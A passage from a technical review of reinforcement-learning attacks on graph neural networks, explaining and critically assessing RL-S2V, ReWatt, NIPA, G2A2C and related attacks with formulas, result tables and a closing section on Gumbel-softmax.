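Now a single sample is enough. The subtraction does not bias the estimate, because for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the average reward removes all the noise in this example, but it leaves some when there are more actions or the probabilities are unequal. The attacker also has to estimate the average, which differs between states because some targets are easier to attack than others. Actor-critic attackers such as G2A2C train a second network, the critic, to make this estimate.

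### Three early attackers

The attackers of 2018 to 2020 already differed in almost every part of the decision process.

| | RL-S2V | ReWatt | NIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | change the class of a node or a whole graph | change the class of a whole graph | lower accuracy on the graph's unlabelled nodes |
| State | current graph and target | current graph | current graph and the injected nodes' labels |
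| Action | add or delete an edge | move one end of an edge | link an injected node and set its class label |
| Reward | 1 or -1 at the end | 1 for success, a small penalty for every other step | 1 or -1 after every step |
| Source of the reward | victim's labels | victim's labels | attacker's own surrogate |
| Learning method | Q-learning | policy gradient | Q-learning |

### RL-S2V

Dai and colleagues named their attacker after reinforcement learning and structure2vec, the GNN that computes its node representations. The main difficulty was the number of possible edges. They split the choice of an edge into two choices of a node, with a separate value function for each:

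$$Q^{1}(s, a^{(1)}) = \max_{a^{(2)}} Q^{2}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)})$$

The attacker first picks the node with the highest $Q^1$, then the partner with the highest $Q^2$. On Cora, this means comparing 2,708 values for each end of the edge instead of about 3.7 million for all node pairs. But $Q^1$ has to predict how good the best partner will be before the attacker looks for one.

The attacker receives a reward only at the last step, with no discount. If the victim returns class scores, the attacker can use the victim's loss as the final reward instead of 1 or -1. Dai and colleagues tried an actor-critic method in preliminary experiments but found Q-learning more stable. They train a single pair of value functions on many targets, so the attacker can attack new targets without further queries.

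The node classification test used a GCN as the victim, and the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target node. The Finance graph has about 2.4 million nodes and represents one day's transactions at an e-commerce company. The table gives the victim's accuracy.

| Attack | Access | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
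| Random deletion | none | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Largest gradient | white-box | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | class scores | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | labels only | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Every deletion tried | | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V comes within a point of the best possible attack using only labels. But the last row shows that there were few enough options to try them all, which also requires only labels. In this test, reinforcement learning is of little use to an attacker who may query the victim model about the target.

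The learned policy can also attack targets that it is not allowed to query, which exhaustive search cannot do. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy on these targets from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions and 70.8% for the best deletions. Across the four graphs, RL-S2V achieved between 55% and 93% of the largest possible drop.

Dai and colleagues also attacked a structure2vec model that classified random graphs by whether they had one, two or three connected parts. The correct answer is easy to compute, so they could rule out changes that altered it. On graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a victim with five rounds of message passing from 97.9% to 49.5%. Choosing edges by gradient lowered it only to 75.5%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the victim's final step, which pools all nodes into one representation, makes the gradients of most edges similar.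 A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered graphs and recombines the most damaging ones, lowered accuracy to 42.5%. It beat RL-S2V in all twelve combinations of graph size and victim depth, although, unlike RL-S2V, it could see class scores. On graphs with 15 to 20 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the five-round victim's accuracy only from 99.1% to 91.3%.

### ReWatt

Adding or deleting edges changes the number of edges in a graph, which a defender might notice. Ma and colleagues therefore limited their attacker, ReWatt, to rewiring. Each rewiring removes the edge between a first and a second node, then connects the first node to a third that was two steps away from it. This preserves the total degree of the nodes, but the second node loses a neighbour and the third gains one. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2024 survey, is therefore inaccurate when it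 describes rewiring as preserving the degrees of the nodes.

The policy draws the three nodes in stages, with a network for each stage:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p_{\text{edge}} \cdot p_{\text{first}} \cdot p_{\text{third}}$$

The attack picks an existing edge, then decides which end to keep, then picks the new neighbour. Splitting the action this way serves the same purpose as in RL-S2V, but the attack doesn't need to estimate values. The action's probability is the product of the probabilities of the three decisions, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score-function gradient reaches all three networks at once.

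If the budget is $K$ rewirings, each step that does not change the label receives a reward of $-1/K$. For a graph with 200 edges and a budget of 3%, $K$ is 6. Without a discount, success on the third rewiring gives a total reward of $1 - 2/6 \approx 0.67$, and six failures give -1. The penalty encourages short attacks, and because it is inversely proportional to the budget, a complete failure gives the same total on large and small graphs.

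Ma and colleagues trained the attacker on one set of graphs and tested it on another. The victim was a three-layer GCN, and the graphs came from two Reddit datasets and one dataset from the film database IMDB. A rewiring changes two edges, so they allowed RL-S2V two edge changes for each rewiring. The table gives the share of test graphs whose predicted label changed.

| Dataset | Attacker | 1 rewiring | 2 rewirings | 3 rewirings |
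|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | ReWatt | 14.4% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| | RL-S2V | 9.5% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | ReWatt | 9.0% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| | RL-S2V | 4.5% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| IMDB-MULTI | ReWatt | 23.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | RL-S2V | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

Only the IMDB result shows a clear advantage. The test set for REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains about 100 graphs, so the difference at one rewiring comes from four or five graphs, and it disappears with a larger budget. On IMDB, RL-S2V does worse with six edge changes than with four. A larger budget can't hurt an ideal attacker, so RL-S2V's training probably went wrong, and the comparison may be weak evidence about rewiring or policy gradients themselves.

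The comparison with random rewiring is better evidence that the policy learned something. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K with a budget of 3% of the edges, ReWatt changed the label of 38.7% of the graphs. Random rewiring changed 21.6% when it could use the whole budget, and 9.5% when limited to as many changes as ReWatt made. Allowing ReWatt to choose any third node raised its rate to 42.8%, so the restriction to nodes two steps away lowered the rate by about four points.

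Rewiring also did less visible damage. Ma and colleagues compared the graphs that ReWatt had successfully attacked with copies given the same number of edge additions and deletions. The average number of separate parts per graph rose from 2.6 to 3.0 after rewiring and to 5.2 after additions and deletions.

### NIPA

Sun and colleagues applied Q-learning to node injection in NIPA (node injection poisoning attack). The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but has no access to the victim model. All injected nodes are present from the start, without links. In each action, the attacker chooses an injected node, a node to link it to, and a class label for the injected node. The label matters because the victim will later train on it.

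Using a separate value function for each part of the decision reduces the number of options the attacker has to compare. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 7 classes, an attacker with 28 false nodes would otherwise have to compare about 556,000 combinations at every step. With three stages, the attacker compares 28 options, then 2,838, then 7.

NIPA computes its reward with a surrogate GCN trained on the poisoned graph. A step earns 1 if the surrogate's error on the labelled nodes goes up and -1 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Sun and colleagues chose this over the error rate because a single edge barely changes that rate, which could slow training. However, this reward ignores the size of the change, so a step that causes one extra error earns as much as a step that causes fifty.

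Sun and colleagues then trained a GCN on each poisoned graph and measured its accuracy on the unlabelled nodes. The table gives the results when the attacker adds 10% more nodes, with as many links per node as real nodes have on average.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Random links and labels | 71.5% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Links by gradient, random labels | 66.9% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
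| NIPA with random labels | 63.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| NIPA | 62.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |

NIPA is 5 to 6.5 points stronger than the gradient-based attack, but the gap is only 1 to 3 points when the attack adds just 1% more nodes to the graph. Most of NIPA's advantage comes from its choice of links. Learning the labels too adds 1 to 2.3 points, less than the standard deviation over the five runs. Random links and labels cause 38% to 63% of the damage NIPA does, so a good part of the effect requires no strategy.

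### Why features do not fit into a list of actions

NIPA learns the links and labels of the injected nodes, but not their features. Each injected node gets the average feature vector of the real nodes plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Sun and colleagues leave learning the features to future work.

Features are hard for Q-learning because of the maximum in the Bellman equation. In their GA2C preprint, Ju and colleagues consider a node with 1,000 binary features, of which 20 may be active. The number of possible feature vectors is

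$$\binom{1000}{20} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{41}$$

and Q-learning in its plain form needs a value for each. Continuous features are worse, since there is no finite list to compare. Tao and colleagues suspect that the size of the action space is the reason why NIPA does not generate features.

This argument rules out a flat list, but not Q-learning altogether. RL-S2V's trick for edges would also work for binary features. An attacker who activates 20 features one at a time compares 1,000 options, then 999, and so on, for a total of 19,810 values. However, this makes the episode longer. An isolated node has no effect on the victim, so the attacker would make 20 choices without any reward and learn whether they were any good only after adding an edge.

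A policy can handle features more compactly by giving each one its own probability of being active. With 1,000 features, 1,000 numbers then define a distribution over all possible vectors. The probability of a sampled vector is the product of 1,000 factors, which is all the score-function gradient needs. However, the number of active features varies from sample to sample, so the budget has to be enforced separately, and a single reward has to serve as feedback on all 1,000 choices. Ju and colleagues chose an actor-critic method because it avoids enumerating the possible vectors.

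### How well NIPA's features hold up

The noise in NIPA's features is large compared with real data. Citeseer has 3,703 binary features, one per word, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature has a typical length of about $\sqrt{3703} \approx 61$. A document that contains 100 of the words has a feature vector of length 10. The injected nodes are therefore extreme outliers on Citeseer, although they were meant to resemble real ones.

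Tao and colleagues reimplemented NIPA, since its code was not public, and adapted it to evasion with one injected node and one edge. They started from the average features of the injected node's class, added the same noise, and converted the result to binary features to make the node less conspicuous. On Citeseer, the attack raised a GCN's misclassification rate on the targets from 22.04% to 22.99%, and a GAT's from 21.09% to 21.56%. In the original poisoning setting, without the conversion, their version reproduced the published performance. They conclude that NIPA's success came from the continuous features.

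The size of the noise supports this explanation, but besides changing the features, the evasion test used a much smaller budget. An already trained victim also does not use an injected node's label, so one of NIPA's three choices lost its direct effect. NIPA also did poorly on the Reddit subgraph, where continuous features were allowed, raising the GCN's misclassification rate only from 8.15% to 10.54%.

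A test with better features partly separates the two problems. Ju and colleagues gave NIPA the features that G2A2C had generated and let it choose only the edges. On Citeseer, the misclassification rate was 21.1% with NIPA's own features, the same as on the clean graph, and 33.5% with the generated ones. On Reddit, it rose from 12.5% to 44.2%. However, the figures for NIPA with its own features may not be new measurements. After rounding, those for Citeseer, Reddit and ogbn-products match the ones Tao and colleagues reported for a GAT, although Ju and colleagues describe their victim as a GCN. The generated features also helped on Cora, which Tao and colleagues did not use, but the effect was smaller. NIPA reached 18.6% with its own features and 25.3% with the generated ones, against a clean rate of 18.4%.

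## Actor-critic training of a learned edge sampler

The generated features that helped NIPA came from G2A2C (Gradient-free Graph Advantage Actor Critic), which learns both the features and the links of an injected node. The attacker trains a node generator to produce the features, an edge sampler to choose the links, and a critic to predict future reward. "Gradient-free" means that the victim model supplies class scores but no gradients, though the attacker's own networks still learn by gradient descent.

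G2A2C and its earlier version, GA2C, use the same general method. The formulas and settings below come from the GA2C preprint, in which Ju and colleagues describe the attack for binary features.

### One episode

For a single target node, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker extracts the subgraph within two steps of the target, which is the range of a two-layer victim.
2. The node generator applies two graph convolution layers to the subgraph, pools the results into a summary of the neighbourhood, and combines it with the target's own representation to get a score for each possible feature. The attacker averages these scores with the mean features of the subgraph, so that the new node resembles its surroundings, and draws the active features at random from the result.
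3. The edge sampler gives every node in the graph a probability. The attacker draws one node and links the injected node to it.
4. The attacker queries the victim on the changed graph and computes a reward.
5. If the target's predicted class has changed, the episode ends. Otherwise the attacker goes back to step 3 for another edge. When the edge budget runs out, the attacker starts again at step 1 with a new node, until the node budget runs out too.

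Each edge requires one query. On Cora, where nodes have about four links on average, an episode with three injected nodes takes up to 12 queries, plus one for the clean graph.

### The reward

The reward for an edge is the increase in the victim's loss:

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}(G'_{t+1}, \hat{y}) - \mathcal{L}(G'_t, \hat{y})$$

Here $G'_t$ is the graph before the edge, $G'_{t+1}$ is the graph after it, and $\hat{y}$ is the class the victim predicted for the target on the clean graph. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of $\hat{y}$. Suppose two edges lower this probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51 to 0.92, so the rewards are 0.29 and 0.41. Without a discount, the rewards always add up to the total increase in loss.

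The attacker wants to change the predicted class, which a higher loss does not guarantee. Lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.50 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45 gives a reward of only 0.11 but may change the class. The attacker therefore gets an extra reward if the predicted class has changed by the end of the episode.

Creating a node earns no reward by itself, so its features pay off only through the edges that follow.

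### The critic and the three losses

The critic applies two graph convolution layers to the current graph, then combines the target's representation with the victim's current class scores to predict the return. An attacker who sees only labels would therefore have to modify both the critic and the reward to use them.

Writing $V$ for the critic's prediction, $x_i$ for the injected node's features and $\beta_f$ for the feature budget, the policy, value and feature losses are

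$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log p(a_t \mid G'_t)\,\big(R_t - V(G'_t)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \big|V(G'_t) - R_t\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_f = \Big(\sum_i x_i - \beta_f\Big)^2$$

The policy loss uses the score-function method with the critic as baseline, so the advantage is $R_t - V(G'_t)$. In the example with two edges, suppose the second edge changes the class and the extra reward is 1. With the preprint's discount of 0.95, the return from the first edge is $0.29 + 0.95 \cdot 1.41 \approx 1.62$. If the critic predicted 1.2, the advantage is 0.42 and training makes the first edge more likely. If it predicted 2.0, the advantage is -0.38 and training makes that edge less likely, even though the attack succeeded.

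The value loss trains the critic to match the observed returns. Because this loss is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median return, not the mean. If 70% of attempts from some state return 0.3 and 30% return 1.6, the median is 0.3 and the mean is 0.69. Either is a valid baseline, but the median can leave the gradient noisier when successes are rare.

The feature loss is a penalty, so it encourages the generator to stay near the budget but doesn't guarantee that it will. It can also be large compared with the policy loss. With a budget of 20, a node with 25 active features adds 25 to the total loss, while an edge with probability 0.18 and an advantage of 0.42 adds 0.72. Ju and colleagues add the three losses without weights, so the number of features probably matters more than the success of the attack early in training.

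They also call the training "experience replay", which usually means learning from old episodes, as Q-learning can. But their algorithm starts each attack with an empty memory and updates the networks when the attack ends, so the attacker learns only from its current behaviour, as the policy gradient requires.

They stop training when the accuracy on the test nodes has not improved for 100 epochs, and keep the best model. A real attacker who is allowed to query the victim about the targets could do the same, because the answers reveal which version works best. But the results don't measure how well the policy would do on targets that weren't used to select it. Tao and colleagues instead tested their attack, G-NIA, on a fifth of the nodes, which they had used neither to train it nor to decide when to stop.

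### The edge-probability formula

The edge sampler applies its own two graph convolution layers to the whole graph, including the injected node. This gives each node $j$ a representation $h_j$ of 64 numbers. The sampler appends the injected node's feature vector $x_a$ to each $h_j$ and multiplies the result by a vector of learned weights $w$. For a target $v$, the probability of drawing node $j$ is

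$$p_j = \frac{\exp\big(w^{\top}[h_j \,\|\, x_a] + A'_{vj}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(w^{\top}[h_k \,\|\, x_a] + A'_{vk}\big)}$$

where $\|$ joins two vectors end to end and $A'_{vj}$ is 1 if $j$ is a neighbour of the target and 0 otherwise. The number inside the exponential is the node's logit.

The term $A'_{vj}$ gives the target's neighbours a bonus of 1. Suppose there are 40 candidates with equal learned scores, and three of them are neighbours of the target. Without the bonus, their joint probability is $3/40 = 0.075$. With it, the probability is

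$$\frac{3e}{3e + 37} \approx 0.18$$

The bonus multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.72$. If all 2,708 nodes of Cora are candidates, an untrained sampler would still draw one of the three neighbours only about once in 330 attempts, compared with once in 900 without the bonus. The bonus therefore helps the attacker find useful edges sooner, but the sampler has to learn most of the preference itself.

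The target itself gets no bonus, because the adjacency matrix has a 0 in that position. In the example with 40 candidates, if the target is one of the other 37, its probability drops slightly, from 2.5% to 2.2%. The bonus therefore favours linking the injected node to the target's neighbours over linking it directly to the target.

The second term of the learned score, $w_h^{\top} h_j + w_x^{\top} x_a$, is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the formula's fraction. The injected node's features can therefore influence the choice only through the representations $h_j$, and before the first edge is added, those features don't reach any other node. The representations also don't indicate which node is the target. Taken literally, the formula gives the same distribution over first edges for every target, apart from the bonus. G-NIA avoids this problem because Tao and colleagues feed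 the target's representation and the injected node's features into a scoring network with a hidden layer, where they don't cancel.

### Training without the bonus

Ju and colleagues also trained the attacker without the bonus, with three injected nodes per target. The table gives the victim's accuracy after the attack.

| Version | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |
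| Without the bonus | 51.6% | 57.2% | 53.1% |

Without the bonus, the final results were almost the same, but training took noticeably longer. The paper gives no figure for the difference. This fits the purpose of the bonus, which is to save the attacker some of the early search.

However, it does not fit the formula. Without the bonus, the sampler would have no information about which node is the target when it chooses the first edge. On Cora, a target and its neighbours make up on average only about five of the 2,708 nodes, so a sampler that treats all targets alike would rarely draw one of them. Such an attack could hardly lower accuracy from 81.5% to 57.2%. The implementation probably gives the sampler more information about the target than the published formula does.

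### When the victim's architecture changes

The G2A2C paper compares the attack on a GCN with the same attack on a GAT, using one injected node and one edge. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) designed one of the competing attacks, TDGIA, for a different purpose. TDGIA lowers the accuracy of unknown models on tens of thousands of targets at once by injecting up to 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each. It doesn't use reinforcement learning or query the victim.

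TDGIA chooses the edges first. For a target with $d_v$ neighbours and an edge budget of $b$ per injected node, it computes

$$\lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\, b}} + \frac{0.1}{d_v}$$

The first term follows the weights in a GCN, and the second follows those in a GNN that averages neighbours equally. With a budget of 100 edges, a target with three neighbours gets a value of 0.085 and a target with 100 neighbours gets 0.010. The attacker adjusts these values by a surrogate model's confidence in each target's predicted class, then links the new nodes to the targets with the highest scores. In tests on a large citation graph, this rule caused nearly twice the accuracy loss of random or evenly spread links.

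The attacker then optimises the features with the surrogate's gradient. The loss for a target drops to zero once the probability of its original class is below about 1.8%, so targets that are already clearly misclassified no longer affect the optimisation.

The misclassification rates on Cora, where the clean rate for the GCN is 18.4%, are as follows:

| Attack | GCN | GAT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
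| G2A2C | 36.3% | 33.4% | -2.9 |
| TDGIA | 29.5% | 28.3% | -1.2 |
| G-NIA | 24.3% | 22.1% | -2.2 |

G2A2C is the strongest attack on both victims. Ju and colleagues say it is robust to changes of architecture because it is gradient-free. The table does not support this explanation, because TDGIA depends entirely on a surrogate's gradients and loses less than half as many points as G2A2C when the architecture changes.

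The figures also measure different things for different attacks. The instructions in Ju's *Source Code for AAAI'23 paper* list the victim's architecture as a setting of each run. This suggests that G2A2C was trained afresh on the GAT's outputs, whereas TDGIA and G-NIA had to rely on a surrogate. If so, the drop of 2.9 points reflects how much harder the GAT is to attack, not how well a learned policy transfers to a new model. Testing transfer would require training the attacker on the GCN and then using it on the GAT without further queries.

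G-NIA provides better evidence that the wrong surrogate can make an attack less effective. On Citeseer, it made a GAT misclassify 73.7% of targets when Tao and colleagues trained it with the GAT's own gradients, but only the 36.5% reported earlier when they used a GCN as the surrogate. The graph, victim and attack method were the same, so the surrogate accounts for the whole difference. On Reddit, however, the misclassification rate with the GCN surrogate was still 94.6%.

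Zou and colleagues found that TDGIA's effectiveness also depends on the surrogate. They attacked 12 defended models from a 2020 competition with different surrogates. A weighted average of the victims' accuracies fell by 8.1 points when the surrogate was a GCN and by 4.9 when it was GraphSAGE. They suggest that the GCN works best because most other GNNs derive from it. If they are right, moving from a GCN to a GAT is a mild test of robustness.

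G-NIA's 73.7% also shows that using gradients does not weaken an attack when they come from the victim model. G2A2C's advantage over surrogate-based attacks comes from getting feedback from the actual victim, so the label "gradient-free" emphasizes the wrong feature.

### How much the edge sampler contributes

Measuring what the edge sampler adds requires holding the features fixed and changing only the links. In the closest published comparison, Ju and colleagues kept G2A2C's generated node features but let Nettack, a 2018 attack that greedily picks changes on a simplified GNN, choose the links. On Cora, with one node and one edge, this combination produced a misclassification rate of 27.4%, compared with 36.3% for the full G2A2C. Its increase over the clean rate was half as large as the full G2A2C's.

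The preprint reports a fuller set of combinations, using one injected node with as many edges as an average node. The table gives the GCN's accuracy.

| Features | Links | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | Random | 70.2% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Random | Nettack | 68.7% | 79.2% | 76.0% |
| Random | Edge sampler | 68.8% | 78.8% | 75.3% |
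| Generated | Random | 68.2% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Generated | Nettack | 65.3% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Generated | Edge sampler | 62.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |

With random features, the edge sampler and Nettack differ by at most 0.7 points, and Nettack is slightly ahead on Citeseer. With generated features, the sampler is ahead by 2.7 to 9.9 points. The choice of links may matter only when the node has harmful features to pass on. Another possibility is that the generator and sampler were trained together, so the features suit the links this sampler tends to choose and put Nettack at a disadvantage. Training a new generator for each method of choosing links would distinguish between these explanations.

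Neither set of results includes the simplest rule, which is to link the generated node directly to the target. There is a good reason to expect this rule to do well. Take a two-layer GCN without its activation functions, and a target with four neighbours that have four links each. The injected node's features enter the target's final representation with these weights:

| Links of the injected node | Weight |
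|---|---|
| The target only | 0.19 |
| One neighbour of the target only | 0.05 |
| The target and three of its neighbours | 0.16 |

In this simplified model, a single link to the target always gives the injected features at least one and a half times the weight that a single link to a neighbour gives them. The edge sampler may therefore have learned little more than to find the target. In the one-edge test, two attacks that use the same features and both link to the target must get the same result. Some of the 8.9-point gap between G2A2C and Nettack could therefore come from Nettack linking the injected node elsewhere.

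The random links in the preprint are not a good substitute for this baseline, although they go only to the target and its neighbours. Four links among five candidates include the target 80% of the time, but they spread the injected node's influence more thinly than a single direct link. GA2C also stops as soon as the class changes, so it can succeed after one edge. Ju and colleagues describe this stopping rule only for GA2C. If the random attack always used its full edge budget, part of the gap between the two attacks comes from this rule.

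TDGIA gives a rough idea of what the direct link can achieve. It links injected nodes only to targets, so with one target and one edge it must use the direct link. On Cora it reached 29.5% with features from a surrogate. Better features could explain the entire 6.8-point gap between TDGIA and G2A2C, because G2A2C trains its node generator on the victim model's outputs.

Tao and colleagues tested the choice of edge in G-NIA by replacing it with a random pick from the target and its neighbours. On Reddit, the attack lost about half of its effect. This shows that a bad edge weakens the attack even within the immediate neighbourhood, but it doesn't show whether a learned choice is better than always picking the target.

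*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and Zuo, 2025) presents QUGIA, a more recent attack that does well without learning which edges to add. QUGIA links each injected node to a target and to some randomly chosen neighbours of that target. It copies the target's features to the new node, then searches for a small number of changes to them, keeping those that lower the victim model's confidence in the correct class. The paper compares QUGIA with G2A2C on six graphs, with the same maximum number of queries per node. Both attacks try to cause as many errors as possible across the whole test set.

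The table gives the average accuracy of three undefended victim models when the attacker added 5% more nodes. Accuracy is close to 100% where the attack did little damage, well above what a GCN normally achieves on Cora, so the averages probably include only nodes that the models classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2A2C | 95.3% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
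| TDGIA | 89.9% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| QUGIA | 81.5% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

G2A2C is weaker than TDGIA on all four graphs, although the difference on arXiv is within the noise. Liu, Huang and Zuo attribute this to its focus on single targets, which prevents it from dividing the budget well among many. The query cap may matter just as much, because G2A2C has to train three networks from the victim's outputs. TDGIA also had the advantage of a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. The comparison is therefore consistent with G2A2C's lead in the single-target test. It also shows that an attack can be strong with a fixed rule for the links and a good search for the features.

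### Budgets and computing time

Ju and colleagues varied GA2C's three budgets and found that the number of injected nodes mattered most. With one, two and three injected nodes per target, accuracy fell to 62.6%, 57.6% and 51.8% on Citeseer, and to 61.3%, 53.3% and 52.8% on Pubmed. The third node lowered accuracy on Pubmed by only 0.5 percentage points.

The edge budget had the second-largest effect. Accuracy dropped below 50% when each injected node could have twice the average number of edges on Citeseer, or two and a half times the average on Cora. The feature budget mattered least, and raising it beyond one and a half times the average had no further effect.

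This ranking arises partly because each extra node brings its own edges and features, so tripling the node budget also triples the total number of edges and active features. A fairer comparison would hold those totals fixed and test whether twelve edges do more damage on one node or spread over three.

The main limitation Ju and colleagues acknowledge is that the attack is sequential. The edge sampler needs the previous edge in the graph before it can choose the next one, so the attacker cannot compute the steps of an episode in parallel. Each step also runs the sampler on the whole graph, so total computation grows with the product of the number of injected nodes, the number of edges per injected node and the number of edges in the graph. The attacker can still work on several targets at once because their episodes are independent. With the default budget in Ju's code of one node and one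 edge, the limitation hardly matters because each episode has only one edge to choose.

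## How Gumbel-softmax makes a discrete choice differentiable

GA2C's edge sampler learns through the score-function gradient. That gradient is a weak signal for the node generator, because a single reward covers all 1,433 features on Cora. Ju and colleagues therefore draw the features with Gumbel-softmax, which replaces a discrete draw with a continuous, differentiable one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed the method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) developed it independently in *The Concrete Distribution*.

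### The Gumbel-max trick

Suppose a network gives $n$ options the logits $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ and should pick option $k$ with the softmax probability $e^{\theta_k}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_i e^{\theta_i}$. One way to make this draw is to add random noise to each logit and take the option with the largest total:

$$k = \arg\max_i\,(\theta_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The noise $g_i$ then follows the Gumbel distribution, in which a value falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

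This particular noise gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Option $k$ wins with a total of $m$ if its own total is $m$ and all the others are lower. The density of its total at $m$ is $e^{\theta_k - m}\exp(-e^{\theta_k - m})$, and each other option $i$ stays below $m$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\theta_i - m})$. Multiplying these terms and integrating over $m$ gives

$$P(k \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\theta_k - m}\exp\!\big(-Z e^{-m}\big)\,dm = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{Z}$$

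because the integrand is $e^{\theta_k}/Z$ times the derivative of $\exp(-Ze^{-m})$, which rises from 0 to 1.

Three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the noise added to the logits is 0.1, 1.5 and -0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and -0.3. This draw picks option 2, which has the largest total, even though option 1 is the most likely.

The noise does not depend on the logits, so once it is drawn, the choice is a deterministic function of the logits. In the same way, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ turns standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ into a draw with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This rewriting is called reparameterization. It is enough to make the normal draw differentiable, since the slope with respect to $\mu$ is 1. But the Gumbel-max choice is still a step function. In the example, raising the first logit by 0.3 changes nothing, and raising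 it by 0.5 changes the winner. As Maddison and colleagues point out, the derivative is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined.

### Replacing the maximum with a softmax

Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the maximum with a softmax at a temperature $\tau$:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

For the draw above, the result is about (0.39, 0.58, 0.04) at temperature 1 and (0.02, 0.98, 0.00) at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, the three entries are nearly equal, at about (0.35, 0.37, 0.28). The largest entry is always the option that the Gumbel-max trick would have picked, so setting it to 1 and the others to 0 gives a correct draw at any temperature.

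The vector is now differentiable. The derivative of $y_i$ with respect to its own logit is $y_i(1-y_i)/\tau$. For option 1, this is 0.24 at temperature 1 and 0.18 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0.01 it is practically zero, because the draw is too far from a tie for this temperature.

### One binary feature

A binary feature has two options, on and off, so only the difference between their totals matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, and one can draw it as $L = \log u - \log(1-u)$. If the feature should be on with probability $p$, its logit is $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the relaxed version is

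$$X = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell + L)/\tau}}$$

This is a relaxed Bernoulli variable. It rounds to 1 with probability exactly $p$.

Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, use a small problem to show what can go wrong. A program chooses a bit $b$ at random and tries to minimise the loss

$$f(b) = (b - 0.45)^2$$

The loss is 0.2025 for $b = 0$ and 0.3025 for $b = 1$, so the best policy is always to choose 0. If the program chooses 1 with probability $p$, the expected loss is $0.2025 + 0.1p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $0.1\,p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.3$ the true gradient is 0.021, which is positive, so gradient descent correctly lowers $p$.

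The relaxed estimate from one draw is $f'(X)\,X(1-X)/\tau$. Its average and standard deviation at $p = 0.3$ depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.010 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.86 |
| True gradient | 0.021 | |

At temperature 1 the average has the wrong sign. Many relaxed values lie well between 0 and 1, and the loss is lowest at 0.45, so training moves towards a value that a real bit cannot have. The same problem occurred with the half-edges, which changed two predictions at once but could not remain half-edges after rounding. When Tucker and colleagues trained with this kind of relaxation, the program settled on choosing at random instead of always choosing 0. Lowering the temperature was enough to fix this.

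Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient estimate from a single draw much noisier. At temperature 0.01, only about 1.2% of draws give an $X$ between 0.05 and 0.95. The slope of $X$ can reach 25 for these draws and is close to zero for nearly all others, so the program has to average many draws to get a usable gradient.

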